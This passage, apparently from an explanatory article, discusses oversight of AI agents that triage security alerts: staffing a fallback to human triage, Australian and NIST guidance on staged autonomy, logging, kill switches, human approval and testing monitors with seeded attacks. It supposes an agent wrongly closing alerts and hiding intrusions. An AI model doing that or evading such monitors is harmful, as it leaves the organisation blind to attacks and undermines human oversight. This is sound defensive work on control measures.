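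Returning to human triage requires people who can do it. D3 Security describes a common sales pitch in which a company replaces five tier 1 analysts with software that costs less than one of them. If such a company gets 100 alerts a day and its agent normally escalates eight, fully suspending the agent would give the remaining staff more than 12 times their usual queue. Many alerts would go unread, which may be worse than letting a weakened agent close them. The SOC has to decide in advance which alert types people will take back first, and practise the handover.

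### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the most detailed advice. They ask organisations to expand an agent's access and autonomy in stages, evaluate it continuously, and reduce its autonomy when it fails. They also want logs of the tools the agent used and the information it retrieved, monitoring for drift, a way to return to an earlier version, and audits that combine human review with automated log analysis. They say an agent should, by default, stop and pass the matter to a person when it is uncertain.

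Most of this advice suits a SOC, but two points fit less well. The agencies advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Triage involves confidential records, and a wrong closure can hide an intrusion, so a strict reading would rule out letting an agent close alerts. The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Their examples don't include closing an alert, though a mistake there can do just as much harm, so a SOC that follows the advice should add it to the actions that need approval.

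US guidance specific to this problem is still developing. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with two US security agencies, mainly addresses developers of highly capable agents ("super intelligence" here means AI). Its practices are voluntary, but two of them suit a SOC, namely building a way to stop an agent quickly and testing the monitors. A SOC could test its monitors by deliberately disconnecting a log source and checking whether anyone gets a warning. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

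Rao and colleagues leave open how often organisations should monitor a deployed system and what should trigger a new evaluation. For now, a SOC has to choose its own number of seeded attacks and its own alarm threshold, based on how many missed attacks it can tolerate and how many alerts its staff could take back from the agent.
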